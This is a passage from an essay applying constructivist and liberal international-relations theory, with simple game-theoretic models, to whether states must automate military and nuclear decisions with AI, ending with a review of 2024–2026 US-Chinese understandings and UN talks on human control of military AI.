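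Automating nuclear command risks an enormous loss, but weaker nuclear states have more to gain by doing it. For a country whose submarines can survive an attack, even a tiny chance of error makes automation a bad choice, whatever its rivals do. A weaker state could reasonably accept a risk that the stronger one would refuse, and the stronger one would then face that risk too.

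## The constructivist reply: the pressure depends on shared beliefs

In the games so far, neither state can change the payoffs. Premise 6 is the similar claim that, in the real world, no state or group of states can change the conditions that push them all to automate. This would be hard to dispute if those conditions were only anarchy and the distribution of power, because nobody is about to create a world government. Constructivists think the pressure also depends on what states believe about one another, and states formed those beliefs and have sometimes changed them.

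Wendt (1992) set out the best-known version of this argument in *Anarchy is what states make of it*. He accepted the realists' description of a competitive, self-help world but rejected their explanation of it. His argument has three steps.

1. Anarchy and the distribution of power don't tell a state whom to fear.
2. States learn whom to fear from how others treat them.
3. What they have learned in this way, they can unlearn.

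### Learning whom to fear

Canada and Cuba are both much weaker neighbors of the United States under the same anarchy, but American military power means something very different to each. Wendt (1995) made the same point in *Constructing International Politics*, arguing that five hundred British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones do. Few realists would advise the United States to fear Britain, but Waltz left friendship and enmity out of his definition of structure, so he can't use them to explain the difference.

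Realists can describe the friendship between the United States and Britain as a product of shared enemies. In 1930 the American army and navy approved a plan for war with the British Empire, and the two countries became close allies only when they faced Germany, Japan and then the Soviet Union. But the friendship outlasted all three threats. Waltz predicted in 1993 that NATO had only years left, and the alliance's membership has since doubled. He later attributed NATO's survival to America's wish to keep its hold on European policy.

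In his 1995 reply to Mearsheimer, Wendt accepted all five assumptions of offensive realism, including that no state can be certain of another's intentions, but denied that fear follows from them. He wrote that he couldn't be certain of walking safely to class either, but that a possible attack may still be very unlikely.

To explain how states learn to fear, Wendt imagines two strangers, whom he calls ego and alter. Both want to survive, and neither wants conquest. Ego makes a gesture, such as stepping forward, waving a weapon or putting it down. Alter has to guess what ego means, partly by considering what it would mean if it made the same gesture. Alter then responds, ego interprets the response, and after enough rounds each has a settled view of the other.

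A cautious realist would advise both strangers to assume the worst, since a mistake could be fatal. Wendt replies that people could never form a society if they acted on the worst case rather than the likely one. In his example, people would treat aliens as enemies if they arrived in a thousand spaceships and destroyed New York. But if a single ship came and seemed to offer peace, people would stay alert and probably try to reassure the visitors, because attacking could turn dangerous strangers into enemies.

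Some invented figures show how this learning could work. Suppose a peaceful state makes a reassuring gesture 80 per cent of the time, and a hostile state, which sometimes pretends, does so 40 per cent of the time. Otherwise each makes a threat. A government that starts 50 per cent confident that its neighbour is peaceful should be 67 per cent confident after one reassuring gesture, 80 per cent after two and 89 per cent after three. If the third gesture is a threat instead, its confidence should fall from 80 to 57 per cent, which is too low to justify restraint in the original stag hunt if only a peaceful neighbour would hold back.

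States have ideas about outsiders before they meet them. E-International Relations' *An Ontological Review of Wendt’s ‘Anarchy Is What States Make of It’* discusses the objection, from the political scientists Naeem Inayatullah and David Blaney, that Wendt neglects these ideas. The Spaniards who landed in Mexico in 1519, for example, already had firm views about heathens. American and Chinese officials likewise judge each other's AI with decades of history in mind, so a friendly gesture may have to overcome a lot of suspicion.

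Wendt concedes that under anarchy "one predator will best a hundred pacifists", because the other states have to arm or suffer. But he argues that the damage an aggressor does depends on what those states have already learned about one another. If they trust each other, they can combine against the aggressor, as a coalition did when Iraq seized Kuwait. If they are already suspicious, each may face it alone, and they may fall out once they have defeated it.

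### Enemies, rivals and friends

In *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), Wendt described three cultures of anarchy, each based on a different idea of what states are to one another. He named them loosely after Hobbes, Locke and Kant.

| Culture | How states see one another | What they expect | How they might view a neighbour's automated air defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbesian | Enemies | Others may try to destroy them and will respect no limits | As cover for an attack |
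| Lockean | Rivals | Others may fight over interests but accept their right to exist | As an advantage in future disputes |
| Kantian | Friends | Others will settle disputes peacefully and help if someone attacks | As protection they might share |

Wendt thought most modern states lived in a Lockean culture. In the 1992 article he asked what stops Nigeria from seizing Togo, or Australia from occupying Vanuatu. Either could win easily, and he doubted that sanctions would hurt them much. He concluded that Nigeria and Australia have no interest in conquest because they recognise their neighbours' sovereignty. A realist might say instead that Australia would gain too little from Vanuatu to justify the effort of governing it.

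Wendt claims that dealing with others can change what a state wants as well as what it expects. He notes that economists might call this interdependent utility, in which each side counts part of the other's gain or loss as its own. This can change the game even when the weapons stay the same. In the original prisoner's dilemma, mutual restraint was worth 4, delegating alone 5, mutual delegation 2 and restraint alone 0. If each state adds half of the other's payoff to its own, these become 6, 5, 3 and 2.5. The game is now a stag hunt, and a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other will. If the states are enemies and each subtracts the other's whole payoff from its own, the figures become 0, 5, 0 and −5, and both will delegate.

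States may follow the rules of a culture because others force them to, because doing so serves their interests, or because they think the rules are right. In the chapter *Three cultures of anarchy*, Wendt concludes from this that states should find shared ideas easy to give up if the ideas matter as little as realists think, but very hard to change if they have become part of how states see themselves, as constructivists often argue. An official who talks about an AI race only to get a larger budget may stop when the money arrives, but one who believes in the race may take a rival's restraint for a trick.

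Wendt named four causes that can move states towards a friendlier culture: interdependence, a common fate, growing similarity and self-restraint. A shared danger of losing control of AI would be a common fate if governments believed in it. Wendt also thought the system was unlikely to move backwards. Russia's relations with Ukraine and much of Europe have moved backwards, although Wendt could reply that one pair of states can become enemies without changing the culture of the whole system.

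### Nuclear and chemical taboos

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that fear of retaliation can't fully explain why no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. The United States had little retaliation to fear in the early years, and in 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state agreed that the taboo would have to be destroyed, but it survived. Some 58,000 American soldiers later died in Vietnam, and the United States lost that war without using a nuclear weapon. In 1991 the first President Bush privately ruled out nuclear retaliation even if Iraq used chemical weapons, though his secretary of state let Iraq think otherwise.

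Realists can find practical reasons for restraint in the same cases. In 1967 a group of scientists advising the Pentagon studied the use of small nuclear weapons in Vietnam and concluded that it would bring little military advantage and might lead others to supply such weapons for attacks on crowded American bases. In 1991 the United States could defeat Iraq without nuclear weapons. The American public also may not feel the taboo strongly. In 2017 Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino reported a survey about an imagined war with Iran, in which nearly 60 per cent of Americans approved of killing two million Iranian civilians with a nuclear weapon to save 20,000 American soldiers. But Tannenwald's evidence concerns people who might have had to order a nuclear strike, a decision the survey respondents did not face.

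Richard Price made a similar case in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). Many weapons, including crossbows and firearms, caused outrage when they were new, but armies got used to them. Gas is an exception. Governments first agreed to ban gas shells in 1899, before any army had used them on a large scale. Both sides broke the ban in the First World War, but the stigma survived. In the Second World War, Germany had nerve gases that the Allies lacked but did not use them in battle, even when it was losing.

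Realists usually explain this by deterrence, which clearly mattered but can't be the whole explanation. German leaders wrongly believed that the Allies had nerve gas too. In 1944 Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider using gas on Germany and compared moral objections to changing fashions in skirt length, but they advised against it, partly because the Germans would retaliate. Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, where neither had to fear a reply in kind. But fear of retaliation did not stop Britain and Germany from bombing each other's cities.

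A taboo on delegating attacks to AI would be harder to maintain than the taboos on nuclear and chemical weapons. Everyone can tell when a country has used a nuclear weapon, and doctors can usually identify the victims of gas, but a drone strike looks the same whether or not a person approved it. Gas and nuclear weapons were also hard to use without endangering one's own troops or provoking escalation, while many commanders would find drones that choose their own targets very useful.

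### Gorbachev's change of policy

Wendt's main example of unlearning is Gorbachev, whom he presents as trying to change the rivalry itself. Soviet doctrine held that conflict between socialist and capitalist states was inevitable. In Wendt's account, that consensus broke down in the 1980s, and Soviet leaders began to ask how their own conduct had kept the conflict going. Next, they treated the West as if it were already a partner, hoping it would become one. The last stage depended on the West, because a state that makes concessions and gets nothing back will soon stop making them.

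Gorbachev told the Communist Party congress in 1986 that security between the superpowers could only be mutual. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Gorbachev also withdrew Soviet troops from Afghanistan and let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall in 1989. A country that thought only about relative strength would have found these steps hard to accept.

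The American political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth gave the main realist reading in 2000. They argued that the Soviet Union was in decline, spent at least twice the share of its income on defence that the United States did, and could no longer afford the competition. On this view, Gorbachev's new ideas were a sensible response to weakness. Wendt himself lists economic and military failure among the causes, along with Western reassurance that nobody meant to invade.

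But economic decline doesn't always make a state retreat. Soviet growth had been slowing since the 1970s, yet Gorbachev's predecessors kept arming. North Korea built nuclear weapons even though its economy collapsed in the 1990s. Weakness probably explains why Soviet leaders were ready to reconsider their policy, while Gorbachev's ideas help to explain why they chose conciliation over a smaller but more fearful defence. For premise 6, the realist reading also gives less reason to hope that his success can be repeated with AI, since neither the United States nor China is in a comparable decline.

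### Who built the story of an AI race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, applies the constructivist question to AI in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He argues that the story of a US-Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall et al.). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a related argument that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the real race to AGI is mainly among American companies.

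In April 2026 he developed the argument in *When the Chips Are Down*, a paper written with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Lu's article for Transformer, based on the paper, traces American fears to 2017, when China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition could cause American companies to fall behind Chinese ones. Opponents of a Californian AI safety bill made a similar argument in 2024.

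Some of the people who spread the story had no commercial motive. Lu reports that the Biden administration's policy owed much to researchers who worried about catastrophic risks from AI and thought that whoever reached AGI first might gain a permanent advantage. A foundation concerned with such risks funded two of the organisations that shaped this thinking, and Lu discloses that the same foundation is Transformer's main funder.

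China's aims matter more than who describes them. Lu notes that China's main AI blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The government also hasn't pooled the country's computing power, which a serious state-led attempt to build either would probably require. Rendall and colleagues add that neither the United States nor China shows the secrecy and technology controls of the early nuclear arms race.

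Some evidence, however, suggests that China is pursuing AGI. Its five-year plan, released in March 2026, promises to "explore development paths" for general AI, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Zhipu had raised only about $2 billion, against the $13 billion that Microsoft alone put into OpenAI, but a shortage of money and chips doesn't prove a lack of ambition. A commentary from the Lowy Institute describes Chinese developers as "doggedly in pursuit" of American models and predicts that they will follow closely if Americans reach superintelligence. A government can also hide its aims, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons.

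On balance, the evidence supports a limited version of Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim. American companies and officials have described a Chinese race to superintelligence with much more confidence than the public record allows. That criticism mostly doesn't apply to the rivalry in military AI. China's armed forces adopted "intelligentization" as official doctrine regardless of what the American AI industry said about AGI, and an American general can worry about Chinese drones over Taiwan without believing in superintelligence.

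### How a belief in a race can come true

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. Arms races can begin this way. When John F. Kennedy ran for president in 1960, he said that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, although it had only a handful ready to fire. Air Force intelligence had produced some of the highest estimates of Soviet missiles, and the Air Force wanted more missiles of its own. Nikita Khrushchev had added to the mistake by boasting that Soviet factories produced missiles like sausages. The United States went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more than a thousand long-range missiles too. The Cuban missile crisis had given Soviet leaders a separate reason to build them.

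Something similar may be happening with AI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American policy came to have two aims, helping American companies reach AGI and slowing China down, the latter most visibly through the export controls of October 2022. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns of a snowball effect, in which harsher American controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, perhaps over Taiwan. Officials in Washington could then cite China's response as proof that they had been right.

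Belief in a race also changes who wins arguments inside each country. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* notes that talk of a race makes AI developers look like strategic assets, which helps to justify projects as large as Stargate, a $500 billion plan for American data centres. In China, such talk can weaken people who favour caution. Lu recounts that the American AI plan came out during a 2025 conference in Shanghai, and that a Chinese participant said its opening line about a race for "global dominance" made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails.

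*Counter considerations on AI arms races* observes that supporters of racing usually reply that China would race anyway. If so, American restraint would achieve little, but if not, the United States may be creating the competitor it fears. Once the United States has started racing, it is hard to tell which is true, because China would be building as fast as it could whether it had always meant to race or felt forced to.

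### What realists say in reply

Dale Copeland, a realist at the University of Virginia, reviewed Wendt's 1999 book in *The Constructivist Challenge to Structural Realism* (2000). He objected, as offensive realists do to costly signals, that intentions can change later. Wendt had set domestic politics aside to study how states shape each other, and Copeland argued that this weakened his case. If domestic politics can give a country new aims, as it did in Gorbachev's Soviet Union, it can also replace a friendly government with a hostile one, whatever its neighbours have done to earn its trust.

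In the earlier example, three reassuring gestures left a government 89 per cent confident that its neighbour was peaceful. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that a peaceful neighbour turns hostile, and nothing else happens, that confidence falls to 80 per cent after one year and 65 per cent after three. Trust therefore needs regular renewal. France and Germany renew theirs through constant dealings with each other, but Washington and Beijing have far fewer regular dealings.

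Mearsheimer objects that norms rarely prevail when survival is at stake. He argued in his 1994 article, *The False Promise of International Institutions*, that states had behaved as realists expect for centuries, whatever ideas were in fashion. For example, the United States entered the First World War partly because German submarines sank merchant ships without warning, and in the 1930s the main naval powers, including Germany and Japan, agreed not to do this. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the American navy ordered its own submarines to sink Japanese merchant ships without warning.

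Wendt answered that war and power politics are the exception even now, since most states obey most international law most of the time. He added that even if power politics were common, this wouldn't prove the realist explanation, because states could also behave that way after learning to distrust one another. That is a fair point about theory, but it doesn't help a government deciding what to do about a distrustful neighbour.

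The most serious difficulty is that a shared belief may be changeable in principle but beyond any one state's power to change. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on 3 September 1967. The old rule was only a convention, but a driver who had abandoned it alone the week before would have caused a crash. Sweden's government could move everyone at once, but states have no government above them that could do the same. Wendt accepts much of this. He writes that once states have built a competitive system, it rewards competition and punishes altruism, and that leaders who have made promises to voters and allies based on the old assumptions will resist new assumptions.

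Premise 6 is therefore false as a universal claim but nearly true for many individual states. Gorbachev could change a superpower's relations with its main rival because he had thousands of nuclear weapons to fall back on and a rival willing to respond. The United States or China could probably take the first step on AI at similar risk. Estonia could not make Russia less hostile by keeping its officers in charge of every drone, and it would be unwise to try.

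### How using weapons changes the norms

Constructivists don't have to be optimists. Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, who study autonomous weapons at the University of Southern Denmark, argued in a 2018 article that states create norms by developing, testing and using weapons as well as by debating them in public. Armies that use automated systems gradually establish how much human control is acceptable, often without announcing a rule. Diplomats who later try to write a standard may find that military practice has already set a low one.

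Few people objected when the operators of air defence systems such as the Patriot had only seconds to accept or reject the computer's judgement. Governments can now cite those systems as proof that such limited supervision is normal. American policy requires "appropriate" human judgement, which leaves plenty of room for standards to loosen in this way, because what officers consider appropriate depends partly on what they are used to.

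A realist would say that armies adopted these systems because missiles are fast, and that the norm followed. This is probably true of the Patriot, but the norm can then spread to decisions that are less urgent. If officers come to regard a few seconds' glance as adequate control for missiles, they may accept the same for a list of suspected militants, even though they have hours to check it. A government that insisted on properly investigating each name might then look old-fashioned to its own officers, even if no rival had threatened it.

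## The liberal reply: institutions can change what is rational

Constructivists expect restraint when governments change their minds about each other. Liberal institutionalists think it can come sooner, because two governments that still distrust each other may have good reason to hold back if they must deal with each other again and can detect each other's cheating. If this is right, states can escape the pressure to automate even under anarchy, and premise 6 is false.

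Robert Axelrod, an American political scientist, tested the idea by inviting game theorists to write computer programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma against one another, about 200 rounds at a time. As he recounts in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the simplest program, tit for tat, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Axelrod announced the result and held a second tournament with 62 entries, and tit for tat won again. It can never outscore its opponent in a single match, but it won overall because it scored well by cooperating with so many opponents, while more aggressive programs lowered each other's scores.

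Axelrod saw the same pattern on the Western Front in the First World War, where British and German units that faced each other for weeks often stopped trying to kill each other. Gunners fired at the same harmless spot at the same time each day. Generals who wanted their troops to fight ended these truces by ordering raids on enemy trenches. They couldn't tell whether a gunner had missed on purpose, but soldiers couldn't fake a raid because it produced prisoners or casualties.

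In *Achieving Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), Axelrod and Robert Keohane, a leading liberal institutionalist, applied this reasoning to states. They argued that the "shadow of the future" deters cheating best when governments think far ahead, the stakes are spread over regular dealings rather than decided all at once, and each side learns quickly and reliably what the other has done. Keohane thought that institutions helped mainly by supplying such information and making later agreements easier to reach, and that they did not need an army to enforce their rules.

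### When holding back pays

Suppose A and B play the original prisoner's dilemma every year, with payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0, and each will delegate permanently if it catches the other delegating. Let *w* be the weight A puts on next year's payoff compared with this year's. It is close to 1 for a patient government and lower for one that cares mostly about the present or doubts that the relationship will last.

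- If A always holds back, it gets 4 + 4*w* + 4*w*² + …, which adds up to 4/(1 − *w*).
- If A delegates now, it gets 5 this year and 2 every year afterwards, which adds up to 5 + 2*w*/(1 − *w*).

Multiplying both sums by (1 − *w*) shows that holding back is at least as good as cheating when 4 ≥ 5 − 3*w*, or when *w* is at least one third. By cheating, A gains one point this year and loses two points in every later year. A government that cares half as much about next year as about this one (*w* = ½) gets 8 from holding back and 7 from cheating.

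This calculation assumes that B notices cheating within a year. If A can cheat unnoticed for five years, it receives 5 each year before its payoff drops to 2. Restraint is then rational only if 4 ≥ 5 − 3*w*⁵, which requires a weight of at least about 0.80.

| Years A can cheat before B responds | Lowest *w* at which A should hold back |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
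| 20 | 0.95 |

A government that discounts the future by 5 per cent a year, and sees a 10 per cent chance each year that the relationship will break down anyway, values next year's payoffs at about 0.86 times this year's. It would keep an agreement if its rival could detect cheating within five years, but not if detection took ten.

Inspections can deter patient governments from cheating even if they often miss violations. If B has a fixed chance *q* of discovering the cheating in any year, A should hold back when *w* is at least 1/(1 + 2*q*). A 50 per cent chance requires a weight of 0.5, and even a 10 per cent chance requires only 0.83.

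Repetition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each government expects the other to delegate forever, both will delegate. In the model, restraint also depends on the victim surviving to retaliate. If a year of secret cheating lets A win a war outright, A has no punishment to fear. Realists think military agreements are fragile for this reason, and they are right about any weapon that could decide a war in its first week.

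### A treaty with inspectors and one without

In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned their countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two governments exchanged lists of missiles and sites, and inspectors from each side checked the lists and watched the other side destroy the weapons. For thirteen years American inspectors also monitored the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, in the Urals, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Because the Votkinsk factory still made the SS-25, a permitted missile with a stage that looked much like part of the banned SS-20, the Americans were allowed to measure what left the factory and X-ray some of it.

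A complete ban made the inspectors' work easier, because finding a single missile after the deadline would have proved a violation. Under a quota, they would have had to count the missiles.

The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. American officials believe that Russia began testing a banned cruise missile as early as 2008, but they did not accuse it publicly until 2014. Russia denied the charge, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. The alleged cheating began after the inspections ended, as the model predicts, but Russia had other motives. Vladimir Putin complained in 2007 that the treaty did not cover Russia's neighbours, several of which were building missiles of the kind it banned. American officials later made a similar complaint about China.

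The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. A government that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, but the accused may have a veto there, as the Soviet Union did. Western governments got their first detailed account of the secret Soviet programme in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain. By then the cheating had gone on for about fifteen years. With a delay that long, the model requires a weight of 0.93.

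The United States complied with the Biological Weapons Convention even though it had no verification system. It had already renounced biological weapons in 1969 because it saw little use for them. This suggests that an unverified treaty can hold among states that don't much want the weapon. It doesn't show that one would hold among states that do, and many generals want AI that can choose targets.

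A limit on delegation would be closer to the biological case. A laboratory can use the same equipment to make a vaccine or a weapon, and a drone looks the same whether a person or software approves its targets. Inspectors who counted drones at a factory gate would not learn who gives the order to fire. Even if they read the software, its owner could replace it the next day.

In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who work on arms control, proposed a partial solution. Armies would keep a sealed, time-stamped record of what the operator saw and did in each attack, and would open it if another state alleged a violation. Such records might have helped settle the argument over Kargu-2 drones in Libya. But there are no attacks to record in peacetime. An army could keep the rule for ten years and drop it when a war began, when it would have the least reason to worry about future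 cooperation.

### Who gains more

Joseph Grieco, an American realist, objected in a 1988 article that liberals had worried about cheating but overlooked a second obstacle to cooperation. States also care about relative gains, or how much they gain from a deal compared with their partner, because the partner may use a larger share against them in a later war. Grieco expressed a state's utility as *U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *V* is the state's own payoff, *W* is its partner's and *k* is how much the state cares about the difference.

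Suppose an agreement would give A 4 and B 6, and that each would get 2 without it. If A cares only about its own payoff, it should sign, since the agreement doubles what it gets. If *k* is 1, the deal is worth 4 − 2 = 2 to A, the same as no deal. If *k* is higher, A should refuse.

Even an equal bargain becomes harder to keep, because the cheater now values its rival's loss as well as its own gain. In the repeated game, the lowest weight at which A should hold back rises from one third to (1 + 5*k*)/(3 + 5*k*), which is 0.5 when *k* is 0.2 and 0.75 when *k* is 1. If *k* is 1 and A also has five years before B responds, the threshold is about 0.94, so relative gains and slow detection together make restraint harder to sustain than either does alone.

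In "The False Promise of International Institutions", Mearsheimer used both obstacles to argue that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and have little influence of their own. He thought cooperation was hardest in military matters, where a state that trusts a cheat may be defeated before it can respond.

Two American political scientists answered Grieco in 1991. Robert Powell argued that a state minds its partner's larger share only if the partner could benefit from using it in a war. If starting a war would do the partner more harm than good, the gap matters much less. Duncan Snidal argued that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows. If A gains 2 from a deal and B gains 4, A falls behind when they are the only two states. But if seven other states gain nothing, A's rivals gain only 0.5 on average, and A gains more than most of them.

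Neither answer fully fits the United States and China. Nuclear weapons make an attack on either homeland close to suicidal, as Powell's argument requires, but a general might still believe that a lead in drones could win a war over Taiwan. Snidal's argument applies less well here because no third country is close to these two in AI. A rule that looks equal may also favor one side. If every strike needs an officer's approval, the side with more trained officers per drone gives up less.

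### Who decides what a state wants

The games all take their payoffs as given. Liberals such as Andrew Moravcsik, who set out this view in a 1997 article, argue that these payoffs come from domestic politics. Governments represent some groups at home more than others, and a change in which groups prevail can change what the state wants from its rivals, even if its rivals have done nothing.

Such a contest is under way in China over American chips. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of comments on their May 2026 summit, Lizzi Lee describes Chinese AI companies that want Nvidia's H200 chips and security officials who fear dependence on them. She suggests watching actual shipments to see which side is winning. Six months later, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of "a paucity of orders", so the security officials seem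 to be ahead, although Bessent has his own reasons for describing Chinese demand that way.

Lee also describes how Chinese officials came to see an interest in AI safety talks. When Anthropic gave only selected users access to Mythos, a model with formidable hacking abilities, the officials at first suspected hype or an excuse to shut China out. Later they began to worry about China's own telephone networks and infrastructure. That danger gave them a reason to want rules about cyberattacks and crisis communication, even if they trusted Washington no more than before.

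Domestic politics can also prevent a deal. Paul Triolo, in the same collection, thinks the thaw between the two countries will last only if both presidents can restrain hardliners at home. Negotiators can exploit such constraints. The political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy in 1988 as a "two-level game" in which negotiators play against foreigners and their own side at once, and may gain by claiming that people at home won't allow a concession.

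### What governments had agreed on military AI by late 2026

The United States and China had reached three understandings by the end of November 2026, and much larger groups of states had voted on resolutions and argued over a treaty. The table shows what each measure limits, who has accepted it and whether anyone can check compliance.

| Measure | What it covers | Who has accepted it | How others can check |
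|---|---|---|---|
| US-Chinese statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | The two governments | They can't |
| US-Chinese dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Talks and messages, but no weapon or decision | The two governments | Each can see whether the other turns up or answers, but not what it leaves out |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | "Major" military operations, on the American account | The two presidents, on the American account | No known method |
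| UN resolution on nuclear command, 2025 | Systems that control nuclear weapons | 118 states voted for it, but it is only a recommendation | No method |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 2025 | Work towards future negotiations | 164 states voted for it, but it is only a recommendation | No method |
| Conventional weapons talks, November 2026 | The drafting of an instrument in 2027 and 2028 | 128 states, which accepted only the task of drafting | Nothing to check yet |

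#### Washington and Beijing

In 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats the statement as a precedent for later talks. But the statement covers only the decision itself, not software that interprets a radar warning or recommends a response, and a president with ten minutes to decide might depend heavily on such software.

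Xi visited the White House in September 2026. The Americans announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese account, which Lonergan quotes, still called it AI and said that "AI must be kept under human control". Its statement that the two countries "can continue their dialogue" is less definite than the American version.

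Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, as Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. In the same interview he described the agreement as a rule that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

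If the first version is correct, a person must take part whenever a drone selects a target, but if the second is correct, a general can order an offensive and let machines select every target in it. Neither version defines "involved", which could describe an officer who studies each strike for an hour or one who approves every strike without examining it. The second version wouldn't require either government to change anything, since no army is known to let software decide whether to start a war.

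It is also uncertain what Xi agreed to, because the description comes from Bessent. The nearest Chinese wording is the September sentence about human control, which concerns AI in general, not military operations. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the rule will work. Bessent runs the Treasury, so a Chinese general would probably want to hear the promise from Hegseth, who runs the armed forces and has ordered them to develop AI agents for everything up to "kill chain execution".

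Such a gap between accounts has a precedent. After the Beijing summit in May, both governments announced a relationship of "strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, compared their statements and found that the Americans mostly meant keeping competition manageable enough to do business, while the Chinese included respect for their "core interests", above all Taiwan, which the White House fact sheet didn't mention. A vague phrase can help two governments sign an agreement, but it also lets each accuse the other of cheating later, perhaps sincerely.

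#### Votes at the United Nations

Late in 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding human control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the NPT Briefing Book's *80th Session of the UN General Assembly* (2026). Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States and Russia had voted against it in committee. The United States had already promised to keep a human in the loop for its own nuclear decisions, so it probably objected less to the principle than to other states demanding it, or to the resolution's wider scope.

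A separate resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), passed by 164 votes to 6. It urged states to finish drafting the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations". Such resolutions have no legal force, but the votes show which states are reluctant. In the previous year's vote on these weapons, only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) lists the states that abstained, including China, India and Israel, but also Ukraine, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. The last five all border Russia and may not want to rule out a weapon they could soon need.

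#### The conventional weapons talks

The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2023 its members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. Support for turning the draft into a treaty grew from 42 states in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines these weapons.

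The members then met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with it. A majority wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal grew weaker. By Friday its supporters were discussing a "framework protocol", though nobody seemed able to explain the term. During the night they replaced "protocol" with "instrument". At about two in the morning the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. Russia's chief delegate reportedly insisted that Moscow had not authorised negotiations of any kind, and other delegates suspected him of playing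 a two-level game.

The experts now have until the end of 2028 to write the instrument, and the members will decide afterwards whether it is binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Russia considers existing law sufficient, while the United States prefers voluntary norms. The Swiss chairman, Julien Thöni, called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it. Thöni has a point, since a weaker mandate keeps Russia and the United States in the talks, but they can also use the next two years to weaken the text further.

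This is a strong example of Mearsheimer's claim that institutions reflect the distribution of power. Every member formally has the same veto, but a small state that used it against 127 others would have a much harder time than Russia did.

Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Governments did this with landmines in 1997, when they left the same convention's slow process and wrote a complete ban. More than 160 states joined, though not the United States, Russia or China. But in 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they would leave because of the threat from Russia. Four of those five had abstained in the 2024 vote on autonomous weapons. A treaty may still stigmatise a weapon without the strongest military powers, but the burden is heaviest for members whose dangerous neighbours have not signed.

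### Confidence-building and Waltz's test

Lonergan classifies the US-Chinese dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. She argues that they are not arms control, because they would not restrain either country's AI and include no enforcement or verification. They could still reduce the risk that an accident leads to war.

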